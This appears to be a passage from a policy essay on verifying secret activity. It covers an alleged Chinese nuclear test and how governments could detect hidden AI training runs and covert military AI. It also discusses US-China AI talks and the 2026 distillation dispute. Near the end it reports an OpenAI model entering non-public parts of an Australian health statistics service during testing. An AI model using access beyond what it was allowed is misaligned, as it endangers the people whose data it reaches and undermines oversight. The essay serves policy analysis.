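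Radiation sensors would help distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Kitov points out that vaporised material from a nuclear explosion can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, even if a cavity has muffled the shock. But the sensors would miss a test that leaked nothing, so they would work best alongside the seismic stations.

A more ambitious idea is to look for neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unimpeded. Unlike ordinary explosives, a nuclear explosion that splits atoms releases an intense burst of them. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) examines whether a detector could rule out a nuclear yield by checking for this burst during permitted experiments. These include subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The detector could stand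 completely apart from the experiment, so foreign observers would not need to see the device or enter the tunnel.

None of these instruments could establish what happened in 2020. A visit to the right tunnel might, but the United States would have to name the tunnel, which could expose how it knew. China would also worry about samples, because radioactive debris can reveal something about a weapon's design, but it could let visitors measure the tunnel without taking any. If they found a large, carefully shaped cavity, China would have to explain it. If they found none, Washington could reply that it was the wrong tunnel or that China had filled the cavity in. Visits to laboratories would be easier to arrange but would do even less to settle the accusation.

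Agreeing to monitor for future tests would therefore be more realistic. China could then stop any secret testing without confessing to it, or show that it wasn't testing if the suspicion was wrong. In May 2026, the United States, Britain and France proposed that the five nuclear powers discuss better ways of detecting tests of any yield. CNN reported that the United States was also preparing its own proposal for verifying that nobody was carrying out low-yield tests, though it was unclear what equipment this would involve.

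Under a launch notification agreement, a government says in advance what type of missile it will launch, from which area, in which direction and during what period. This reveals little, because other countries' satellites can see the launch anyway. Such an agreement might make the next step easier, but it would not confirm or dispel the suspicion of secret nuclear testing at Lop Nur.

The United States is also trying to improve what it can detect from outside. At the end of September 2026 it set off the 16 tons of conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel built to muffle the blast, the second in a series of experiments meant to imitate the alleged Chinese test. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the aim as helping the United States spot such tests. If scientists know what a muffled explosion looks like, Washington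 will depend less on secret sources to argue that one took place. The head of the agency responsible announced the experiment with the words "You cannot evade American innovation". It would be more useful to invite Chinese scientists to the next one, because China could reasonably ask what the United States was blowing up at its old nuclear test site, and the visitors could see for themselves.

### Does exposure strengthen a rule?

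Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing a violation can weaken a rule as well as strengthen it. Most people assume exposure helps, because it shames the violator and warns others. But governments often keep a rule partly because they believe others are keeping it. If they learn that somebody has broken it and escaped punishment, they may decide that they are the only ones still making a sacrifice. The violator's neighbours may also feel threatened and break the rule themselves.

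Suppose one country tests secretly. A second would test if it knew of one violator, a third if it knew of two, and a fourth if it knew of three. While the first test stays secret, the other three do not test. Once somebody exposes it, all four may test, unless the exposure brings a punishment severe enough to deter the second.

Carnegie and Carson support their argument with a formal model and with American records on the spread of nuclear weapons, which show officials keeping quiet about violations partly for this reason. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, expressed a similar fear in July 1969, when he wrote that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb would be almost as dangerous as the bomb itself. He worried that the Soviet Union might respond by giving the Arab states a nuclear guarantee. Such records are good evidence of what officials feared but weaker evidence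 that exposure would have had those effects, since the United States also had political reasons to protect Israel.

In two other cases, a suspected test didn't go ahead after other governments raised their suspicions. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States privately that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and made the charge public within days. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and it didn't test. In 1995 American satellites picked up signs that India was preparing a test. The US ambassador raised the matter privately with Indian officials, the story reached the press in December, and India held off. It tested in May 1998 after hiding its preparations so well that the CIA gave no warning. Indian officials had reportedly learned from the earlier episode what the satellites could detect.

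In both cases the test had not yet taken place, so exposure could still prevent it, and the country could drop its plans without admitting to anything. Washington announced the alleged test at Lop Nur more than five years after it supposedly took place. The announcement might still deter the larger tests that DiNanno said China was preparing, but nobody outside the Chinese government is likely to know whether it has.

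The danger that Carnegie and Carson describe looks greater here because the United States, which made the accusation, is openly considering tests of its own. American officials have cited Chinese and Russian testing as a reason for them. When the US mission to the UN announced Yeaw's October event, it called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Someone trying to persuade India or Pakistan to resume testing could quote that statement.

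The United States would probably lose from a return to nuclear testing. It has carried out 1,054 tests and China 45, so Chinese scientists would learn much more from each new one. Rombach concludes that China and Russia would benefit most if the norm against testing collapsed, and worries that India, Pakistan and North Korea might also test. If the charge against China is true, making it public could free China to test openly.

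The exposure did not put much pressure on China either. In *Nuclear Testing*, a briefing written before the April 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) were certain that the non-aligned countries would not criticise China on the basis of American claims. These countries' own paper condemned moves towards resuming tests, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira read this criticism as aimed at the United States.

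Carnegie and Carson recommend taking evidence of other nuclear suspicions to an inspectorate, which could avoid this problem. For nuclear tests the inspectorate would be the CTBTO, but it can't investigate until the test-ban treaty takes effect, and the United States told the UN in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification.

### Going public first

The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar with Moscow privately some months before making a public accusation, and did the same with the Russian cruise missile more than a year before. It may also have raised the 2020 test privately with China, but neither government has said so. If it didn't, it missed a low-risk chance to raise the matter privately. China could have gained little by stalling, because it had already had more than five years to remove evidence, and the recording from Makanchi would still have been available in the autumn.

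In a private meeting, the Americans could have given the exact minute of the suspected test and asked what had exploded. China could have described a conventional experiment or agreed to talk about sensors. After February, its spokespeople had denied the charge several times, and any official giving a fuller answer would have had to contradict them or explain why they had left out the details. The public link with American testing also gave Beijing an easy way to reply without discussing the signals.

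A private approach was admittedly unlikely to succeed. The United States and China had held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Talks followed the public accusation, which may have helped bring them about. But New START had also just expired, and Trump was seeking an agreement with both Xi and Putin, so the timing is weak evidence that the accusation led to the talks.

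Going public let outsiders test the American evidence. NORSAR and the CTBTO found the signal and explained why it was inconclusive. A private accusation would not have given other governments this check, but Washington could have published the data later, after giving China a few months to explain.

Leaks and speeches have repeatedly interrupted the talks since they began. The report about site visits led Chinese officials to disown an idea that might have helped both sides, and Yeaw held his public event in the same week as the confidential meeting in New York. The United States combined private talks with loud public pressure over the Krasnoyarsk radar and eventually got what it wanted. But Gorbachev wanted a treaty that Washington could withhold, and China has shown little sign of wanting one. Trump said in November that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask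 whether he will give up 2,000 of his.

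## Finding and checking hidden AI training

Training an AI model sends no signal abroad comparable to the seismic waves from an underground explosion at Lop Nur, which seismometers in Kazakhstan can detect. Outsiders can observe only what the work needs, mainly chips, electricity, cooling and people, and a company also needs these to serve ordinary customers. A government may therefore find a rival's data centre and still not know whether anyone there is training a model.

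### How large a hidden run would be

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual yardstick for chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) put its top speed at 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this section assumes that each performs 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum.

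One such chip would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds), so the run would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, they would draw about 42 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the electricity use of 5,000 H100s to that of about 5,500 American homes. At that rate, this run would use as much electricity as about 35,000 homes.

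Many of the chips in use in 2026 are more efficient than the H100, but old ones stay in service. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, estimates that in September 2026 Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, had the computing power of 199,000 H100s and drew 237 megawatts for its computers. That is about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, hardly better than the H100, and the site uses several generations of Google's own chips. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by 2028. The third row of the table assumes a site filled only with a newer chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second on 2 kilowatts, roughly the class of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

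| Hardware | Chips or H100-equivalents for 10^26 operations in 90 days | Power for each | Total power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 32,000 | 1.3 kW | 42 MW |
| Omaha's mix in 2026, without cooling | 32,000 | 1.2 kW | 38 MW |
| A newer chip (assumed figures) | 13,000 | 2 kW | 26 MW |
| Omaha's projected mix in 2028, without cooling | 32,000 | 0.44 kW | 14 MW |

Buildings of this size are common. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, quotes a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The estimate doesn't show how many exceeded 26 or 42 megawatts, and it predates much of the AI building boom. Many of those data centres had nothing to do with AI, which used less than a fifth of the industry's electricity in 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart. But an accuser would have to keep all of them on its list until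 somebody ruled them out.

The public count of chips has bigger gaps. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. If the other 4.5 million chips were each as fast as an H100, they could carry out about 140 runs of this size at once. Most of them presumably belong to ordinary businesses, and intelligence agencies will know where more are. Still, nobody could use the public figures to rule out a hidden run.

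A secret training run could also take place in a known data centre. The Omaha site could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks using all its chips. An accuser that knew of every large data centre in a rival country would still have to find out what each one was used for last month.

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 32,000 H100s to train in 90 days would need about 3,600 two years later.

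Researchers roughly agree on where detection becomes difficult. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise estimates that AI sites stop standing out from other buildings at around 10,000. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could probably hide 5,000 chips, and might spread one training run over several sites of that size. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues, however, that so few companies own large numbers of chips that a government could simply follow their purchases, and that even the separate sites would be too big to keep secret. This is convincing for a government watching its own companies, but less so for one watching a rival state, which won't hand over its companies' purchase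 records.

### What could ground a suspicion

Commercial satellite pictures are the safest evidence to show, because the accused could have bought them too, so showing them reveals no secret source. Large AI sites need massive cooling equipment, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts combine pictures of it with permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. Analysts also use land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The method works abroad too. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger, in China. Such pictures are strong evidence that a large data centre exists and fairly good evidence of its size.

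Infrared images can also help find hidden AI training, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If a supposed warehouse is unusually hot, that is a reason to ask what is inside. If the image comes from a military satellite, though, showing it to the accused reveals how small a temperature difference the satellite can detect. The accuser could blur the image first, but that would make it harder for an outside expert to check.

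Electricity records are good evidence of how active a site is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues consider them less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share, but that depends on how the accuser got them. Published grid statistics are safe to quote, while a reading from inside a rival's power company would reveal that someone there had leaked it or that the accuser had hacked the company.

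Chip purchases are a promising source of evidence because few firms make the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A full set of sales records would show who owns enough chips for a large training run. But smugglers don't keep such records, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by 2025. Even the lower figure is three times what the example needs. If an accuser reveals that it has followed a shipment, the buyer will change its middleman, and the accuser may lose sight of the next shipment.

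Records from other suppliers, who sell the transformers, chillers and network cables, are weaker evidence because hospitals and factories buy some of the same equipment. But an order for an unusual combination can point to an undeclared site. The accuser may have to protect the supplier, which would lose its customer if it were identified, and perhaps the clerk who copied the invoice.

An intercepted conversation can reveal what a training run is for, which the physical evidence cannot. It can also mislead, because engineers boast, use code names and talk about plans that their managers later cancel. If the accusing government quotes the conversation, it will probably lose access to the line. If it only paraphrases, other governments cannot check whether it understood the call correctly.

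Insiders can explain the most about a hidden run, but they also face the greatest risk if they are identified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists people who might know about such a run, including engineers, the officials who ordered the work, builders, maintenance staff, lawyers and purchasing staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, 85 of them core contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254. At two interviews a day, the rate in the earlier example of the weapons site, investigators looking for the source would need about five months to question 287 people and six weeks to question 85. If the accuser mentions the date on which a run crashed and restarted, investigators may be able to narrow the list to the people who worked that night.

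Automation will probably make this worse. Baker and colleagues expect that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, which would leave fewer potential sources and fewer suspects when one of them talks.

An accuser can reveal evidence that a building exists with little risk to its sources, while revealing evidence of what happens inside puts them at much greater risk. The accuser can use an insider's tip to choose which satellite picture to buy, as governments have done with weapons sites. But the accused government can admit that the building exists and say it is used to run a chatbot.

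### Why power use does not show purpose

The chatbot explanation is hard to disprove, because the same chips can train models or run chatbots. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* defines an AI data centre by its specialised hardware, and says companies may use one to experiment on, train or deploy models. Epoch AI could estimate the Omaha site's power and computing capacity, but calls its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the site "speculative". A data centre's purpose can also change. Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data centre and turned to advanced AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

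Training and serving customers use electricity somewhat differently. Demand from customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a training run can keep its chips busy all night. But Scher and Thiergart think power readings would be unreliable if a government were trying to mislead the people reading them. Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose one of 500 data centres is secretly training a model, and a test based on power use is right 95% of the time for both kinds of site. It would probably flag that data centre, but it would also flag about 25 others. Each flagged site would have less than a 4% chance of being the one secretly training a model, which is enough reason to ask a private question but far too little for an accusation.

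Inspectors could check for hidden training by examining the cables between chips, without reading any code. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. New training methods may need less communication, so inspectors would have to lower the speed allowed between groups over time.

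None of this distinguishes a civilian model from a military one. Training a model to plan air strikes can involve the same operations, chips, power use and traffic between chips as training one to plan deliveries. The difference is in the data, which both owners have good reasons to keep secret.

### Covert military AI

A large training run needs a large building, but much military AI doesn't. An army could install software that recognises vehicles on drones it already owns, and the drones would look the same in satellite pictures. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI, which their methods are not designed to detect, may often be enough for narrow military uses.

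Adapting an existing model for a military task, instead of training a new one, might take only 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the run in the example. About 32 H100s could do that in 90 days, drawing 42 kilowatts, as much electricity as a few dozen homes use, and no count of data centres would include a site that small.

An accuser would have to rely on other signs. It might notice in an exercise that drones keep finding targets after jamming has cut them off from their operators. This would suggest that onboard software makes some of the choices, but it wouldn't show which ones, or whether a person approved the targets beforehand. On a battlefield, the accuser might capture a drone and examine its memory, and could show the wreckage to anyone. In peacetime, its best evidence would usually come from an insider or an intercept, so it would face the disclosure dilemma with almost no other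 evidence it could safely share.

Inspections would help much less with weapons software than they do with missiles. Russia could not have changed the 9M729's fuel tank overnight, but an army can replace a weapon's software in minutes, before the inspectors come and again after they leave. The inspectors would also need to read the code, and few armies would show a rival how their weapons choose targets.

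Checking limits on large military models is more realistic than checking limits on small ones, because large models need data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a limit might restrict the use of weapons data in training. However, armies may put the chips used for training on bases that foreigners can't enter. Scher and Thiergart recommend against placing AI data centres in sensitive military facilities for this reason. For small systems, an accuser might do better to ask about conduct, for example whether an officer has to approve each attack. The accused could answer without revealing its software, but the accuser would have little way to check the answer.

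### Three proposals for handling a suspicion

No government has adopted any of the three most detailed proposals for verifying limits on AI training. All three describe what inspectors might check, but they give much less detail about what happens to a tip.

| Proposal | Who receives a tip | What the accused learns | What inspectors could establish without taking secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
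| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Does not settle this | Does not settle this | How many chips a site holds, whether they stay there, and whether their cables are fast enough for training |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | A "verifier", which may be a rival government or a third party | A request for clarification first, then the focus of any investigation | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time, and whether it passes agreed tests |
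| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025 | A new technical body, or any member government | The concern itself, with five days to clarify it | Whether a site holds undeclared chips, and whether they are doing banned work |

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so inspectors could count the chips there, record where they go and install cameras to check that they stay. Tracking can begin with simple tools, and it reveals little about what the owner is doing. An accuser could also ask "Where are the 8,000 chips you bought in March?" with less risk of suggesting that an engineer has talked, because the question could come from a sales record. Tracking works only for chips that somebody has recorded, however. Many of the more advanced methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey also need years of development.

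### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues want several independent checks, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to hide a run. They propose six layers:

- security features inside the AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with repeating part of the declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
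- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They treat satellite pictures and suppliers' records only as supplements, because a capable government could get around them.

The technical layers are meant to account for all the computing at a site. Suppose an owner has 40,000 H100s, which provide 3.6 million chip-days over 90 days. The run in the example needs about 2.9 million. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors choose parts of that work at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If they can account for 95% of the chip-days, the remaining 180,000 are only about 6% of what a secret run would need, so they can rule out such a run. The trusted computers need to show only whether the results matched, so the inspectors never have to take away the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are worth stealing.

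The same margin of error matters more at a larger site. At a site with 199,000 H100-equivalents, 5% of its computing time over 90 days would be enough for nearly a third of the run, and over a year it would be enough for all of it. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips are imprecise, and think they suit a period when small amounts of undeclared computing aren't dangerous.

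A proposed whistleblower programme addresses a problem familiar from inspections, where a visit can give away the source. A company would regularly send many of its relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. An employee could read the company's declarations about his own work on a screen that neither side's representatives could see, and say whether they were true. He might expose a false declaration without knowing that there was a secret project. The two sides would agree beforehand which questions the verifier may ask, so that it couldn't use the visits to collect trade secrets.

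This would protect a source well until the verifier acted on the report. If the verifier then asked about one cluster of chips in one week, the company could work out who knew about that cluster, as it could after any other tip. Baker and colleagues don't discuss this in detail, but their advice on ambiguous findings offers some cover, because the verifier starts by asking for clarification and escalates only if the doubt remains. It can next investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking more of its work at random, and then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it can demand that the owner switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. A pause would stop a dangerous run at a known site without anyone having to prove the run existed. It could also cost an innocent owner a lot of money, so an accuser might use it to hurt a competitor.

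Much of the equipment isn't ready. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, and reading the traffic between chips would require new hardware. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty and kept them under surveillance. In at least one small trial of a related technique, the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests on chips that hide each party's data from the other. The trial helps show that outsiders can test a model without taking it, but both sides were cooperating and the model was not a secret.

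### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size in the earlier example. About 320 H100s could reach that limit in 90 days on less than half a megawatt, far too little for a satellite to pick out. The draft would therefore require owners to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site.

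A government that suspected a violation would notify the accused government, the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. It would not have to attach its evidence. The accused government would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the chemical weapons rules allow. The United States and China would also each run their own intelligence efforts, since neither is likely to trust an international body to gather intelligence for it.

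The technical body would have to give the US and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. This is a serious flaw because it could expose secret sources. If Washington told the technical body that an engineer had described a hidden site in China, Beijing would receive the report. A Chinese employee who contacted the technical body directly would face the same danger. Another clause protects whistleblowers' identities, but even an anonymous report can reveal its source if it contains a detail that only a few people know. The draft needs an exception that keeps a tip from the government it concerns. Without one, each government would probably keep its best intelligence to itself and give the technical body mostly what was already safe to share.

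Under the draft, a country with credible information can request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council has to approve the request by consensus. At first the Council would have only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would keep the inspectors out. The chemical weapons rules exclude the accuser and the accused from the vote, which can't work here because nobody would be left to decide. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, and that limit could replace the vote. Each country would then know the most inspections it had to accept, and an accuser wouldn't need the accused's consent.

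If the Council agreed, the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member country could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both sides would approve the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the agreement. The inspectors could learn a good deal without accessing a model, because anyone who walks into a large data centre can see what it is. Finding out what the chips had been used for would be harder and would require some of the technical checks that Baker and colleagues describe. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, though it acknowledges that other members may find this unfair.

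Whistleblowers would have more protection than under any of the weapons treaties discussed earlier. Members would have to offer them and their families asylum, provide travel documents and help them leave safely. Contracts that forbid employees to report violations would have no force. Asylum would encourage people to come forward and make their evidence easier to use, as Vladimir Pasechnik's defection did with his. An engineer who had left with his family could describe the site to the Council in person, which he could not do while still working there. But the government would notice his departure and could start moving the chips before anyone asked about them.

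The penalties make mistakes dangerous. If there is credible evidence of a serious violation, the draft allows any member to sabotage or bomb the chips as a last resort, and to skip milder measures in an emergency. An innocent government that received a vague question would have five days to work out what its accuser was worried about, and a poor answer might help to justify an attack.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They also concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that a government might use the monitoring against its own people, but they consider these risks smaller than the danger from superintelligence. Someone who doubts that danger has much less reason to accept inspectors in every large data centre, and might prefer a higher limit that fewer sites could reach.

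### Research in 2026

More recent papers address particular gaps. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could train leading models at sea and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the training, which had received little serious study. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, including some aimed at covert projects. Such limits matter because a secret improvement in algorithms could let a government train a banned model with too few chips for anyone to notice. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) draws lessons from past cases on how an office could handle reports from insiders.

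The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite pictures, combined with other methods, as an independent check on permits and company statements.

*How to Catch a GPU* considers hidden capacity the one part of verification that becomes intractable as the limit on computing falls. It adds that if governments could stop new chips from reaching unmonitored buyers, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a stockpile that escaped the first search would become less useful each year, unless better algorithms compensated.

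## Government channels for AI suspicions

No agreement gives one government the right to inspect another's AI work, so a government that suspects a rival has to raise the matter through diplomats. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a new regular dialogue about AI and a new channel for AI incidents. Both are for discussing shared dangers, so either government would have to stretch their wording to use them for an accusation.

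### What the two governments agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), diplomats led both delegations, and the Chinese side used the meeting partly to object to American restrictions on China's AI industry. More than two years then passed without another round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable.

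President Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". He was concerned about third parties at that point and didn't mention the two countries checking on each other.

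The new dialogue first took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Both are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs an army or an intelligence service. Because the two sides discussed AI alongside tariffs, either may also suspect the other of raising an AI concern to win a trade concession.

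Trump and Xi approved the arrangement at their Washington summit later that month, and each government published its own text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text describes a dialogue on AI and a channel for "AI-related incidents", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

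Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Read strictly, his term would cover only systems far more capable than people, so it would exclude an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a website. Nobody seems to intend that, but these two governments haven't used the same word in public for what their channel is about. The US-Soviet commission, by contrast, recorded its agreements in two equally valid versions.

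Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects.

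It is unclear whether the next round took place. The two governments had promised one for November, and a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says they had confirmed the 27th. On 24 November a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the meeting as due that month. No account of it had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Xi called for closer communication about safety risks, according to Global Times (2026).

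The public statements leave out the details that would matter most to an accuser. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they don't specify who will staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert. There is no public sign that a government would have to reply. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

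### Warning and accusing

A government that reports its own incident knows more about it than the government it tells, and has no informant to protect. It risks embarrassment and may reveal something about its systems. If Washington tells Beijing that an American company's AI agent has got into a Chinese power company, nobody has to prove who was responsible, because Washington has already admitted it. Beijing mainly needs practical facts, such as when the agent got in and how to block it.

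Unlike a warning, an accusation requires an agreed rule to cite and some way to check the answer, because the accused party knows the facts and may deny them.

Accounts of Bessent's speech differ on which of these the channel is for. EconoTimes paraphrases him as saying that each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models, which most naturally means the sender's own. Sputnik's version covers any serious incident involving AI, which would let a government also report one it had noticed and thought the other side had caused.

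Many cases would fall between the two. A government that finds an unknown AI agent in its computers may not know whether it is facing an attack or an accident, and could ask, "Is this yours?" The question implies a suspicion, but the other side can answer yes without admitting to bad intent.

### Three suspicions

| Suspicion | Who would probably know first | Does the September wording seem to cover it? |
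| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI agent has broken into foreign computers | The company running the agent, or the victim | Yes |
| A rival is hiding a large training run | The accuser, through intelligence | No, unless something goes wrong with the model |
| A rival has a secret military AI system | The accuser, through intelligence | No, though a malfunction might count |

Something close to the first case has already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and testing. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but the researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government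 could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

The channel could help with this, but only if the company tells its own government quickly. A government might also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The victim could test that explanation by asking which internet addresses the agent had used and asking that the company shut the agent down. If the intrusion then continued from those addresses, the victim would have reason to doubt the explanation. Making these requests wouldn't reveal any of the victim's intelligence.

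A hidden training run doesn't fit the word "incident" well, because an incident is normally something that has gone wrong, and a secret run may be going as planned. If Washington asked about a particular data centre, Beijing could fairly answer that the channel was for something else. The training run would be easier to raise if thieves stole the model or the developers lost control of it.

The dialogue offers a little more room to ask questions than the channel does, because Bessent expects it to cover testing before release. An American official could ask how Chinese developers test their largest models during training, and who in the government sees the results. Asking this would protect the source completely, but the answer would describe normal practice and reveal almost nothing about a site the government was hiding.

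Neither text expressly excludes military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But the two governments left this out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, or how much human involvement would be enough.

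The understanding would make it easier to ask an army whether an officer approves each attack, though the answer would be no easier to check. If a drone malfunctioned and fired on a ship, that would be an incident in the ordinary sense, and the military channels would probably deal with it first.

### The distillation dispute

The main American accusation about Chinese AI in 2026 was public, and it concerned copying through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

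In April 2026 the Financial Times reported on a memo by Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. According to a summary in Haqqin.az, Kratsios said there was evidence of deliberate campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract data from leading American models. The government planned to share intelligence with American AI companies and help coordinate their defences. It accepted that distillation could be lawful, but not when others used it in ways that harmed American work.

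In July, China's commerce ministry responded with its own accusation that many American companies had distilled Chinese models while developing theirs, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry began the claim with "It is understood that" and named no company in that sentence. The claim may be true, but evidence would be hard to collect. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone can download an open-weight model and query it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see the queries.

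On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the advisory. The agencies said that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the developers sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share.

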